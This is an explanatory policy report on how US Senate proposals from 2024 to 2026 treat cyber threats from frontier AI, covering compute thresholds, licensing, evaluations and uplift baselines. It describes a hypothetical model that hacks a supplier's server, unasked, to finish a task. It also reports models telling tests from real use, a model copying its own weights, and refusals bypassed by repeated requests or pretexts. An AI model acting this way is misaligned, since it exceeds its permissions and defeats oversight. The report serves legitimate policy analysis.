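# Cyber threats in US Senate proposals for federal oversight of frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

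## What the proposals regulate and three meanings of cyber risk

Since 2024, US senators have proposed several plans for federal oversight of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most treat cyberattacks as a danger comparable to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Depending on the plan, developers would have to test their models before release, protect them from theft, report incidents or face legal liability for damage. None of the plans had passed the Senate by the start of October 2026, when senators left Washington ahead of the midterm elections. Two bills that both mention "cyber" can cover quite different events, and a bill can cover hacking without using the word.

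### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models of its time. Because the term is relative, a law that uses it needs a cutoff, and each proposal sets its own.

A model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the outputs become useful. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs" (Federal Register, 2023). The weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer and retrain it to drop the developer's safeguards. Much of the security policy in the Senate proposals concerns who holds those files.

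The earlier proposals define their scope by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the threshold counts all the operations used to train a model, however long training takes. For a sense of scale, Executive Order 14110 has a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that peak would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the training threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical peak, so they would take longer.

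The order required companies to report to the Department of Commerce on their training of powerful models, their protection of the weights and the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it as an adversary would. The 10^26 threshold applied only until Commerce defined which models the requirement covered. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but no separate threshold for models built for hacking.

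Less than six months later, four senators adopted the threshold in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), hereafter the 2024 framework. They credited the order and provided for regular review. The threshold then appeared in two bills, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (the 2024 bill) and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (the 2025 bill). President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, eight months before the 2025 bill, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

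A compute threshold is convenient for legislators because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A smaller model with the right training data might be better at breaking into computers than a general model far above the threshold. The threshold is also hard to change. Under the 2024 bill, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, and under the 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but in both cases the threshold would stay the same until Congress acted.

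By 2026 some drafters had stopped using operation counts to define which models to cover. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* covers models that perform at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. A newer presidential order, Executive Order 14409, sets up a classified process that judges models by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order's text in the Federal Register leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Defining models by capability should better identify those that pose these risks, but somebody has to examine a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

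### Three things "cyber" can mean

An imaginary model, Locksmith, is above the compute threshold and unusually good at finding flaws in software. Given the code of a popular email server, it lists weaknesses that a specialist would need weeks to find and writes working programs that exploit them. The server's maker would pay well for that list to learn which flaws to fix, and criminals would pay for it to break into servers.

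*Cyber misuse* is a person deliberately using a model to carry out or prepare a cyberattack. For example, a criminal gang might subscribe to Locksmith, use it to find a vulnerability in a hospital's records system, and lock the records until the hospital pays a ransom. Executive Order 14110 addressed this risk by listing "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" among the marks of a dangerous model.

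*Model security* means protecting the model itself, above all its weights, from theft or leaks. For example, a foreign intelligence service might break into the developer's servers and copy Locksmith. The theft would be just as serious if Locksmith were good at chemistry instead of hacking, and the thieves may have used no AI. The same order required companies to describe separately the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected their weights.

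*Autonomous hacking* is an AI system breaking into computers without having been told to do so. For example, a retailer tells Locksmith to speed up its website. The job requires data on a supplier's server, and Locksmith has no password, so it exploits a flaw to get in, though nobody involved wanted a crime. This possibility was a major concern in the Senate in September 2026, when Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill. Their letter, which Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, cited "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems". An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The closest phrase in the 2023 order concerns models that evade human control through deception, which is not an exact match because Locksmith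 could break into the supplier's server without deceiving anyone.

The three risks overlap in practice, since a thief who steals a model's weights may well misuse them, but a law can address one without the others. If a bill only sets standards for guarding weights, Locksmith's developer can comply in full and still sell subscriptions to the gang. If a bill only requires tests of how much a model helps attackers, Locksmith might pass by refusing to help any attacker, and still break into the supplier's server while doing a task for an honest customer.

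A term's ordinary meaning is a poor guide to which events a clause covers. Warner's July 2026 bill defines "security incident" and "safety incident" separately. The raid on the hospital fits better under the safety definition, which covers events that raise the risk of an AI system's operation endangering life, health or property. Although the raid sounds like a security matter, the security definition concerns people extracting information from an AI system or gaining the means to manipulate it.

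### What a law can attach to a risk

A bill that names a risk has little effect unless it also attaches a duty, a power or a penalty to that risk. The Senate proposals use six tools, and each would affect Locksmith differently.

An evaluation tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Choosing a point of comparison is difficult because search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools already help attackers. The 2024 bill uses a baseline risk, meaning what a person could do to create a threat without access to a covered frontier model. For Locksmith, testers might give the same target to two groups of moderately skilled people, one with the model and one without, and compare how far each group gets. An evaluation only produces information, so Locksmith could still go on sale even if it did alarmingly well at break-ins.

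A licence requires the developer to wait for permission. Under the tiers proposed in the 2024 framework, a regulator could let the developer sell Locksmith to vetted security firms but refuse to let it publish the weights. Under a power to prohibit, the developer can release Locksmith unless an official intervenes. If the agency is too short of staff to act, the model therefore stays off the market under a licence but reaches it under a power to prohibit. The 2024 bill moved from the licence to the power to prohibit. In September 2026, Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

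Compliance reporting is a routine duty to tell the government which tests the developer ran on Locksmith and how it guards the weights, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Such a report could be accurate and still leave out the raid on the hospital. Incident reporting is triggered by an event like the raid, so it needs a definition of an incident and a deadline. A second Warner bill, which reached the Senate floor in September 2026, would have given frontier developers 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In Warner's July bill, reports to the incident database are voluntary.

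Liability determines, after harm occurs, who pays the hospital and who faces prosecution: the gang, the business that was running Locksmith, or the company that built it. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Liability doesn't require an official to examine Locksmith in advance, but the prospect of a lawsuit or a trial puts pressure on the developer. Fines for breaking a rule, by contrast, can apply without any harm. Under the 2024 bill, a developer that skipped the evaluation could owe up to $1 million a day.

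Some of these tools suit one kind of cyber risk much better than another. Evaluation before release works best for cyber misuse, since testers can play the attacker. It does little to prevent theft, which depends on the developer's security, so security standards backed by compliance reports suit that risk better. Autonomous hacking is probably the hardest to catch in advance. Locksmith might behave well in every test and break into the supplier's server a year later, in a situation no tester thought of, so oversight of this risk has to rely more on incident reports and liability.

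### How a Senate bill advances

A new bill goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The 2024 and 2025 bills both went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs in 2026. A committee can hold hearings, rewrite a bill and send it to the full Senate, or it can leave the bill alone, which is what happens to most. To move faster, a senator can ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Warner tried this on 29 September 2026, and Cruz objected. A contested bill usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a simple majority can pass it. Neither party has 60 seats, so the bill needs support from both. The House must then pass the same text, and the president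 must sign it or Congress must override a veto. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress, because unpassed bills lapse when it ends. Senators introduced the 2024 bill fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The bills of 2025 and 2026 belong to the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027.

### The proposals by date

- **16 April 2024:** Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King publish the 2024 framework. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, labels it "enacted", but it is an outline for a law and never had legal force.
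- **19 December 2024:** The same four and Maggie Hassan introduce the 2024 bill, S. 5616.
- **29 September 2025:** Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the 2025 bill, S. 2938, with compulsory testing at the Department of Energy.
- **21 July 2026:** Warner introduces the Secure AI Development Act; the date is from FYI's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Senate negotiators work on a wider bill. On 29 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that it may not appear before the election. Cruz says the same day that work continues with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risk.
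- **29 September 2026:** Warner asks the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act and fails.
- **1 October 2026:** Graham reports the Hawley–Murphy bill on liability for hacking.

The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has also announced a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

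## April 2024: four senators list cyber among four extreme risks

Much of the 2024 framework follows advice that Romney heard at a hearing seven months earlier. On 19 September 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee questioned three specialists about threats from new technology. Hassan chaired the hearing, and Romney was the senior Republican. Both told the witnesses that they gave more weight to AI's dangers than to its benefits.

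### The hearing of September 2023

The witnesses said little about AI and cyberattacks. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, focused on armed drones, engineered pathogens and forged media. Allen's written testimony, *Advanced Technology*, mentions cyberattacks mainly as a comparison. Allen expected political deepfakes, which are realistic AI forgeries of people, to improve as cyberattacks had after clumsy early attempts.

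Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, listed cyber weapons alongside biological and nuclear weapons, then turned to biology. Hassan later asked which technologies terrorists and other non-state groups might use. According to the hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Alstott replied that such groups had tried all three kinds of weapon. Alstott would focus mostly on biological weapons "because of the low barriers on the physical side". Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to find the fissile material, whereas a virus copies itself.

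That reasoning doesn't obviously rank cyber below biology, since a cyberattacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. If biology still ranks first, the reason is probably the scale of the harm. Alstott warned that a lone actor could cause a pandemic that kills millions, but described no comparable cyberattack.

Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, came closest to putting cyber first. The more computer systems people use, including AI systems, the more there is to attack. Murdick said that for groups that want to cause disruption, cybersecurity is "where a lot of those threats will be realized". In written testimony, Murdick (2023) also warned that AI could produce more and better phishing, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Murdick doubted that chatbots gave much help to people trying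 to start a pandemic, because the information was already easy to find.

Hassan also warned that powerful AI systems could behave in ways nobody intended, and gave the example of future systems that manage critical infrastructure. The 2024 framework left this danger out.

Romney mostly wanted to know who should be in charge. Alstott answered that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but none had clear authority over a system likely to get millions of people killed. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed oversight at three points: hardware, training and release. Operators of large computing clusters would report them to the government and check who was using them. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to prevent theft and leaks. Independent assessors would examine the models before training, at intervals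 during it and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches.

The senators later credited the 10^26 figure to Executive Order 14110, but Alstott's testimony included it six weeks before Biden signed the order. The idea of a licence also came from the hearing, where Allen recommended one for the most advanced models. Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a licensing agency in 2023, as Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) recounts.

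### The evidence for each risk

On 16 April 2024 Romney, Reed, Moran and King wrote to the four leaders of the Senate's AI working group: Chuck Schumer (then the majority leader), Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The three-page letter has a two-page framework and 28 footnotes attached. King had worked on cyber policy as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Congress had turned dozens of the commission's recommendations into law, including one to create a National Cyber Director, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

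The senators begin by citing eight government sources for one broad claim, that advanced AI poses security risks "including the development of biological, chemical, cyber, or nuclear weapons". Four are documents: a Defense Department review of biodefence, a State Department advisory board's report on arms control, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, and the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The other four are statements by officials: David Turk, the deputy energy secretary; Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory; Jen Easterly, director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and Christine Abizaid of the National Counterterrorism Center. The senators don't specify which source supports which weapon, and a review of biodefence is weak evidence for a claim about hacking.

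The senators then treat the risks very unequally. They cite the most sources for biology: the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), researchers at Carnegie Mellon, RAND, the firm Gryphon Scientific, a group with members from MIT and Harvard, and a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They concede that a dedicated person can already find much of the information online, but argue that a single AI tool could gather it for people with no expertise.

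Chemical weapons have no separate paragraph. The Carnegie Mellon study is cited for both chemical and biological risks, and quotations from Stevens and a British government report mention chemical weapons briefly. The specific case for nuclear risk relies on one article, in which Matt Korda describes getting a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, so it is a radiological weapon, a category the framework's list of four doesn't mention.

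The senators argue for the cyber risk in three sentences. They write that AI may help defenders but can also help attackers create customised malware and automate attacks at greater scale and speed. They quote the DHS intelligence office, which expected "larger-scale, faster, efficient, and more evasive cyber attacks", and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who warned in July 2023 that attackers would soon have more powerful and adaptable tools. In a footnote they also cite an academic article, two pieces by security companies and a Europol report on ChatGPT. Stevens and the British report mention cyber threats as well. The senators cite fewer sources for cyber than for biology, but far more than for chemical or nuclear weapons.

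Wray and DHS both forecast more and better cyberattacks of a familiar sort, but the senators never explain how such attacks would become "extreme" in the way that a pandemic or a nuclear explosion is. Senators were still arguing over that question in late 2026. The four senators also don't define a cyber weapon, which leaves the boundary between cyber weapons and fraud unclear. The letter's first paragraph lists fraud among the AI problems that other legislation should address, outside the four extreme risks, yet one of the cyber sources is about FraudGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Phishing, one of Murdick's examples, could count as either fraud or a cyber weapon.

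### Which models the framework covers

The oversight proposed in the U.S. Senate letter would cover only models trained using more than 10^26 operations. They must also be either general-purpose models that can handle many different tasks or models intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The sponsors didn't think any such model existed yet. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, describes the covered models as "still yet to be developed". Two months later, Roll Call used the term "frontier models" more loosely, giving ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples.

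The list of intended uses oddly covers defensive work. If a security company used more than 10^26 operations to train a model purely to find and repair flaws in its clients' software, the framework would cover the model because its intended use is cybersecurity. That word ordinarily means defence, so it describes this model more plainly than one built for attacks. There is a case for covering the model anyway, since attackers and defenders need the same knowledge of software flaws. But the company would have to notify the government, guard the weights and wait for a licence, while the developer of an equally large model that only forecasts the weather would have to do none of this.

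The framework would not cover a model below the threshold, even one built only for break-ins. In its response to the senators, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, pointed out that this gap would widen over time. MIRI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, or three times in two years. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model that sat right at the threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the framework would not cover the new model. MIRI expected that the threshold would have to come down over time and wanted the regulator to be able to change it quickly.

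### What each stage asks about cyber risk

The framework follows a model from the purchase of chips to its release, the same path that Alstott had laid out.

At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and make sure they know their customers, especially foreign ones. These duties don't mention hacking, but the checks could still expose a hostile group that tried to train its own hacking model on rented American chips. They would miss a gang that subscribes to someone else's model, because the gang needs very little computing power. Alstott had also wanted the computing clusters to have adequate cybersecurity, but the senators left that out of this stage.

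The development stage covers both cyber misuse and model security. A developer would notify the oversight body before starting a training run and would have to build in safeguards against the four risks. The framework gives no examples, but for cyber, safeguards might mean training the model to refuse requests for malware or watching for customers who probe other people's systems. The developer would also have to meet cybersecurity standards to keep anyone from stealing the model or leaking it early. The senators don't say who would write those standards or how strict they would be. They also leave reporting open, writing only that developers "could be required" to describe what they had done.

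At the deployment stage, the oversight body would evaluate the model and decide whether to grant a licence before anyone outside the company got access. The evaluation "would only consider" whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so the government couldn't hold a model back for other reasons, such as bias or its effect on jobs. Licences would be tiered. A low-risk model could be released as open source, with its weights free to download, while a riskier one might be licensed only for "vetted customers or limited public use".

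### Placing a hacking model in the tiers

Locksmith, the imaginary model that finds and exploits software flaws, would be a hard case. Suppose it refuses when a tester openly asks for a program to break into an email server, but complies when the tester claims to be an engineer checking the company's own systems.

An open-source licence for Locksmith looks out of the question. MIRI warned that people who download a model can undo its refusals quickly and cheaply, and advised treating any model with public weights as if it had no safety training. On that advice, evaluators considering this tier should judge Locksmith by what it can do without its refusals, which is break into servers.

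Limited public use is more plausible. The framework doesn't specify the limits, but the developer could keep the weights on its own servers, block Locksmith from writing attack programs and watch for suspicious patterns of requests. Someone posing as an engineer would still be a problem, because a request to test one's own server and a request to attack somebody else's can be worded identically, and the right answer depends on who is asking. That favours the tier for vetted customers, in which the developer checks identities before giving software makers and security firms Locksmith's full abilities.

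Vetting also has drawbacks. A small hospital with two technicians may never pass, although it needs the help more than a large security firm does. A vetted firm can also have a dishonest employee, or have its login details stolen by the kind of criminal the licence was meant to exclude.

The wording of the evaluation makes the decision even more cautious. If evaluators consider only whether the safeguards are sufficient, they give Locksmith no credit for the flaws it would help defenders fix. That may not matter much for bioweapons risk, because few customers need instructions for making a pathogen. But in cybersecurity the dangerous ability is also the useful one, so evaluating safeguards alone would probably put some models in a stricter tier than weighing risks against benefits would.

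Two careful evaluators could also reasonably disagree about whether Locksmith is low risk, because the framework doesn't define "low risk" or give a point of comparison, such as what an attacker can already do with ordinary tools. It doesn't mention incident reports, penalties or any way to withdraw a licence if Locksmith proves more dangerous than the tests suggested. KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* noted at the time that the letter "contains few specifics". This was partly deliberate, since the senators described the letter as an attempt to start a dialogue.

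### Four candidates to run it

The senators offered four options in response to Romney's question about who should be in charge, but did not choose one. Each option would bring a different amount of cyber expertise.

An interagency body could borrow the most expertise from existing agencies. The model is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks. A similar committee for AI could bring in the government's best cyber specialists, although the framework doesn't name its member agencies.

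Two agencies within the Department of Commerce are relevant. Executive Order 14110 had already directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on evaluating AI-enabled cyber and biological harms. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology, but Allen had told the 2023 hearing that it had only 300 people, while a single Chinese chipmaker reportedly had 800 working to avoid needing American technology. Allen said the bureau's analysts often did their work with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and he thought it needed another $44.6 million a year for export controls alone.

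The senators praise the Department of Energy for overseeing the national laboratories, running some of the government's most powerful computers and having experience with nuclear secrets. They don't mention cybersecurity, although the executive order required the department to build tools for judging whether a model's outputs could lead to CBRN or cyber threats.

A new agency would start with no cyber expertise and would have to hire it. Allen described a dramatic shortage of AI talent in government. The Pentagon's AI centre, where he used to work, was allowed 100 staff and received military personnel who might know nothing about AI. Murdick warned that a new agency would need time and money to become effective, and didn't want Congress to put off other measures in the meantime.

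DHS is missing from the list, although Alstott had named it as a logical home. It is the parent department of CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, and the senators had cited CISA's director and the department's intelligence office as authorities on the threat. They give no reason for leaving it out, though Romney had said at the hearing that the department already had "so much on their plate". CISA's specialists could still have taken part, because the framework calls for experts on loan from other agencies in all four fields, including cybersecurity, whichever body is in charge.

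### Responses to the framework

The senators asked for comments by 17 May 2024. MIRI, whose comments were among the most detailed, called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with people misusing AI, not with AI systems that their developers fail to control. One of its examples was "a model launching a cyberattack to obtain further resources or information". MIRI stressed that this can happen even when the user is well-intentioned and well-informed.

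MIRI was largely right about the text. The letter defines the four risks as the development of weapons, and the sponsors spoke throughout of terrorists, foreign adversaries and other bad actors, although the phrase "AI-enabled extreme risks" in the framework's opening is broad enough to cover autonomous hacking. If Locksmith breaks into a supplier's server while speeding up a shop's website, nobody has developed a weapon and there is no bad actor. An evaluator who could consider only the four risks would have had little reason to test for this kind of break-in.

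MIRI proposed testing for such behaviour from the training stage onwards, since a model could cause harm inside the company before it needed a licence. It also wanted outside audits, and security standards that would stop a model from copying its own weights to a less secure place. Experts test for misuse by picking out the most dangerous actions and seeing whether a person with the model can carry them out. To test for unintended behaviour, however, evaluators would have to establish everything the model can do, and MIRI conceded that nobody yet knew how. It did expect the framework's ordinary measures against theft to give some protection against this risk at first.

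Industry was divided, largely according to whether a company expected to need a licence. The medical imaging division of AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, supported the framework because it applied only to frontier models. In its letter, *Proposed Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (2024), the division asked the senators to keep that limit clear. The endorsement placed no burden on its members, and the letter doesn't discuss licensing.

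IBM opposed licensing for any AI model. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, told reporters in June 2024 that courts should instead hold developers and users liable for harm, Roll Call reported. He also argued that many outside developers examining an open model would spot dangers better than one company checking its own product, and compared the approach to the Linux operating system. The comparison is weak for a hacking model. When outsiders find a flaw in Linux, its maintainers can publish a repair that users want to install, but a criminal with a downloaded copy of Locksmith would not want an update that makes it refuse requests.

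Free-market groups had argued against AI licences before the framework existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate in May 2023, and OpenAI openly favoured licensing that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* responded that licences would burden companies with compliance costs, protect the leading firms from competitors and help China catch up. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, quoted an open-source developer's worry that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could never comply.

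The 10^26 threshold resolves most of that last worry, because nobody trains a model that large at home. But small developers often build on models that larger companies publish, and they would have less to build on if a licence kept the weights private. The senators also didn't specify whether someone who modifies a licensed open model needs a new licence. The point about competition is stronger. The senators wrote that new requirements must not "bar new entrants", but apart from the high threshold they proposed nothing to help a newcomer through the process.

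The working group showed little interest in licensing. Two days after the letter, Young, one of its four recipients, joined three other senators in introducing the Future of AI Innovation Act, which relied on voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk. On 15 May, before the comment period had closed, the group published its own road map for AI legislation. Roll Call found only one mention of existential risks in the road map and its supporting material. The Center for AI Policy wrote in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the "roadmap has no destination". Romney thought a law was unlikely in an election year because the Senate moves "as slow as molasses".

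The bill followed in December 2024. It put the new office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. It also replaced the licence with a power to prohibit a model's release.

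## December 2024: a bill to test frontier models for cyber risk before release

The 2024 bill keeps the framework's central idea of checking frontier models for a short list of extreme risks before release. The senators added radiological threats, so the list became CBRN plus cyber. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce would design a test, developers would run it on their own models, and the office could then examine the results and ban a release. An Under Secretary of Commerce, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the office.

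### Which models and releases the bill covers

The test applies only to models that meet three conditions, according to the bill's text from the U.S. Senate. The model's training must have used more than 10^26 operations. The model must be either general-purpose or built specifically for "cyber capabilities" or for work in biology, chemistry or the nuclear and radiological fields. Users in the United States must also have access to it.

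A model has to meet all three conditions, so the bill doesn't cover a model just because it was built for hacking. Cisco, for example, has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The bill would not require a test of these models, however well they found vulnerabilities, unless Cisco used more than 10^26 operations to train them. The words "cyber capabilities" matter only for a model that exceeds that threshold but isn't general-purpose, as Locksmith, the imaginary hacking model, could be. Most companies that can afford that much computing power will probably want to sell a general-purpose model, which the bill covers anyway.

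Read literally, the condition about American users would exempt unreleased models from the test, because no outside user has access to them yet. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would leave the test with almost nothing to apply to. The senators more likely wanted to exclude foreign models that nobody offers in the United States.

The duty to run the government's test also depends on whether the developer deploys the model, which means releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The definition specifically includes open-source releases but excludes purely internal use. Locksmith's developer could give it to every employee and run it for years without taking that test, though the bill's separate red-teaming and security standards would still apply. MIRI had warned that under the framework a model could do harm inside the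 company before anyone needed a licence, and under the bill it could likewise do harm before the test was required.

The framework left open whether someone who modifies a published frontier model needs new permission. The bill closes that gap by counting anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further) as a developer. If a small firm downloaded a published frontier model, trained it on a collection of exploits and wanted to share the result, it would have to run the test first, even if its own training took very little computing power.

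### A test the developer takes at home

The Under Secretary would have a year from enactment to design the evaluation, with help from eight agencies, including CISA, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. The evaluation would have to measure whether a model can produce outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks beyond a baseline. The office could not require developers to use the evaluation to test for anything else.

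The evaluation must also allow an assessment of the model's weights and the types of data used to train it. The training data could help in judging cyber risk, because a large collection of working exploits would suggest what the developer intended the model to do. It's less clear what assessing the weights would involve, since nobody can reliably determine a model's hacking ability by inspecting them.

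The developer runs the evaluation and submits the results. The sponsors called it a "take-home test" in the announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer is unsupervised and has a large financial stake in the result. It can get a reassuring score without lying by giving the model one attempt and a vague instruction, because the model will do worse than it would with ten attempts and good tools.

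Even a neutral tester can underestimate a model. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of several models, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks and capping the amount of text it could process per attempt. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the results probably understate the open-weight models' skills slightly, because the testers didn't adapt their set-up to those models. The new office could reduce discretion in testing by fixing the number of attempts and the budget in the same way. But frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and fixed limits wouldn't solve that problem.

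The office would write standardised scoring rubrics to judge from the test results whether the developer has built in "sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs. Because the rubrics would assess safeguards rather than abilities, a model with alarming abilities could pass if its safeguards were good enough.

Suppose testers using Locksmith break into 60 of 100 practice servers when its refusals are switched off and 12 when they are on. The rubric would have to specify whether 12 is acceptable, because the bill sets no threshold. If the results look doubtful, the office can demand any "additional materials" it considers necessary for a review. Those might include access to Locksmith itself, so that officials could repeat the test, but the bill doesn't specify this.

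### Uplift over a moving baseline

Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives somebody, over and above the baseline risk. The Under Secretary would set the baseline by measuring a person's ability to create a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". If the measure is the number of practice servers that a person can break into, the calculation is simple:

uplift = servers broken into with the new model − servers broken into without any covered model

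The senators didn't specify how skilled a person they had in mind. AISI sorts its hacking tasks into four levels, from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks that usually take ten years' experience. A model might greatly help the analyst without teaching someone that experienced anything, so the office would have to choose one skill level or test people at several.

It would also have to choose a testing method. AISI tests what a model can do alone, which doesn't show how much the model helps a person. A human-uplift study measures that help by giving people the same task with and without the model. Such studies usually compare a model with what people can find by searching the internet, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

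Another option is to estimate the figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses scenarios that pair a type of attacker with a target and a method, such as a ransomware gang exploiting a flaw in a small company's public website. It estimates the risk in each scenario twice, first assuming that AI gives no significant help and then assuming that every attacker makes full use of it. The difference between the two estimates is the added risk.

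Unlike the researchers' baseline, which excludes all AI, the bill's excludes only covered models. A person in the bill's baseline group could use search engines, ordinary hacking software and any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer.

Some of those smaller models are very capable. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general ability. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4, and Epoch AI's rough guess is that its training took 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the bill's threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. If both estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months using about 1/86 of the computation.

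The index measures general ability, but the pattern in hacking looks similar. On AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The training compute of GLM-5.2 isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated for GLM-5, the first model in the series. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13), or about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold. Unless GLM-5.2 took vastly more compute to train, it belongs in the baseline.

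Safeguards would do little to keep this baseline low. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

An invented example shows how a rising baseline affects the test. The upper rows show how many of 100 practice servers a moderately skilled person breaks into. The lower rows show the new model's uplift, which the office measures in three ways.

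| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| With no AI | 10 | 10 |
| With the best model below the threshold | 20 | 50 |
| With the best covered model already on sale | 40 | 60 |
| With the new model | 60 | 70 |
| **Uplift over no AI** | 50 | 60 |
| **Uplift as the bill defines it** | 40 | 20 |
| **Uplift over everything already available** | 20 | 10 |

The new model of 2028 is more dangerous than that of 2026, but the bill's measure of uplift has halved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this effect to boiling a frog, because the total risk can climb without anyone noticing if the baseline keeps shifting. The lower figure is still accurate in one sense. If anyone can already break into 50 servers with a free model below the threshold, banning the new one prevents less harm than it would have in 2026, but no part of the bill deals with the free model.

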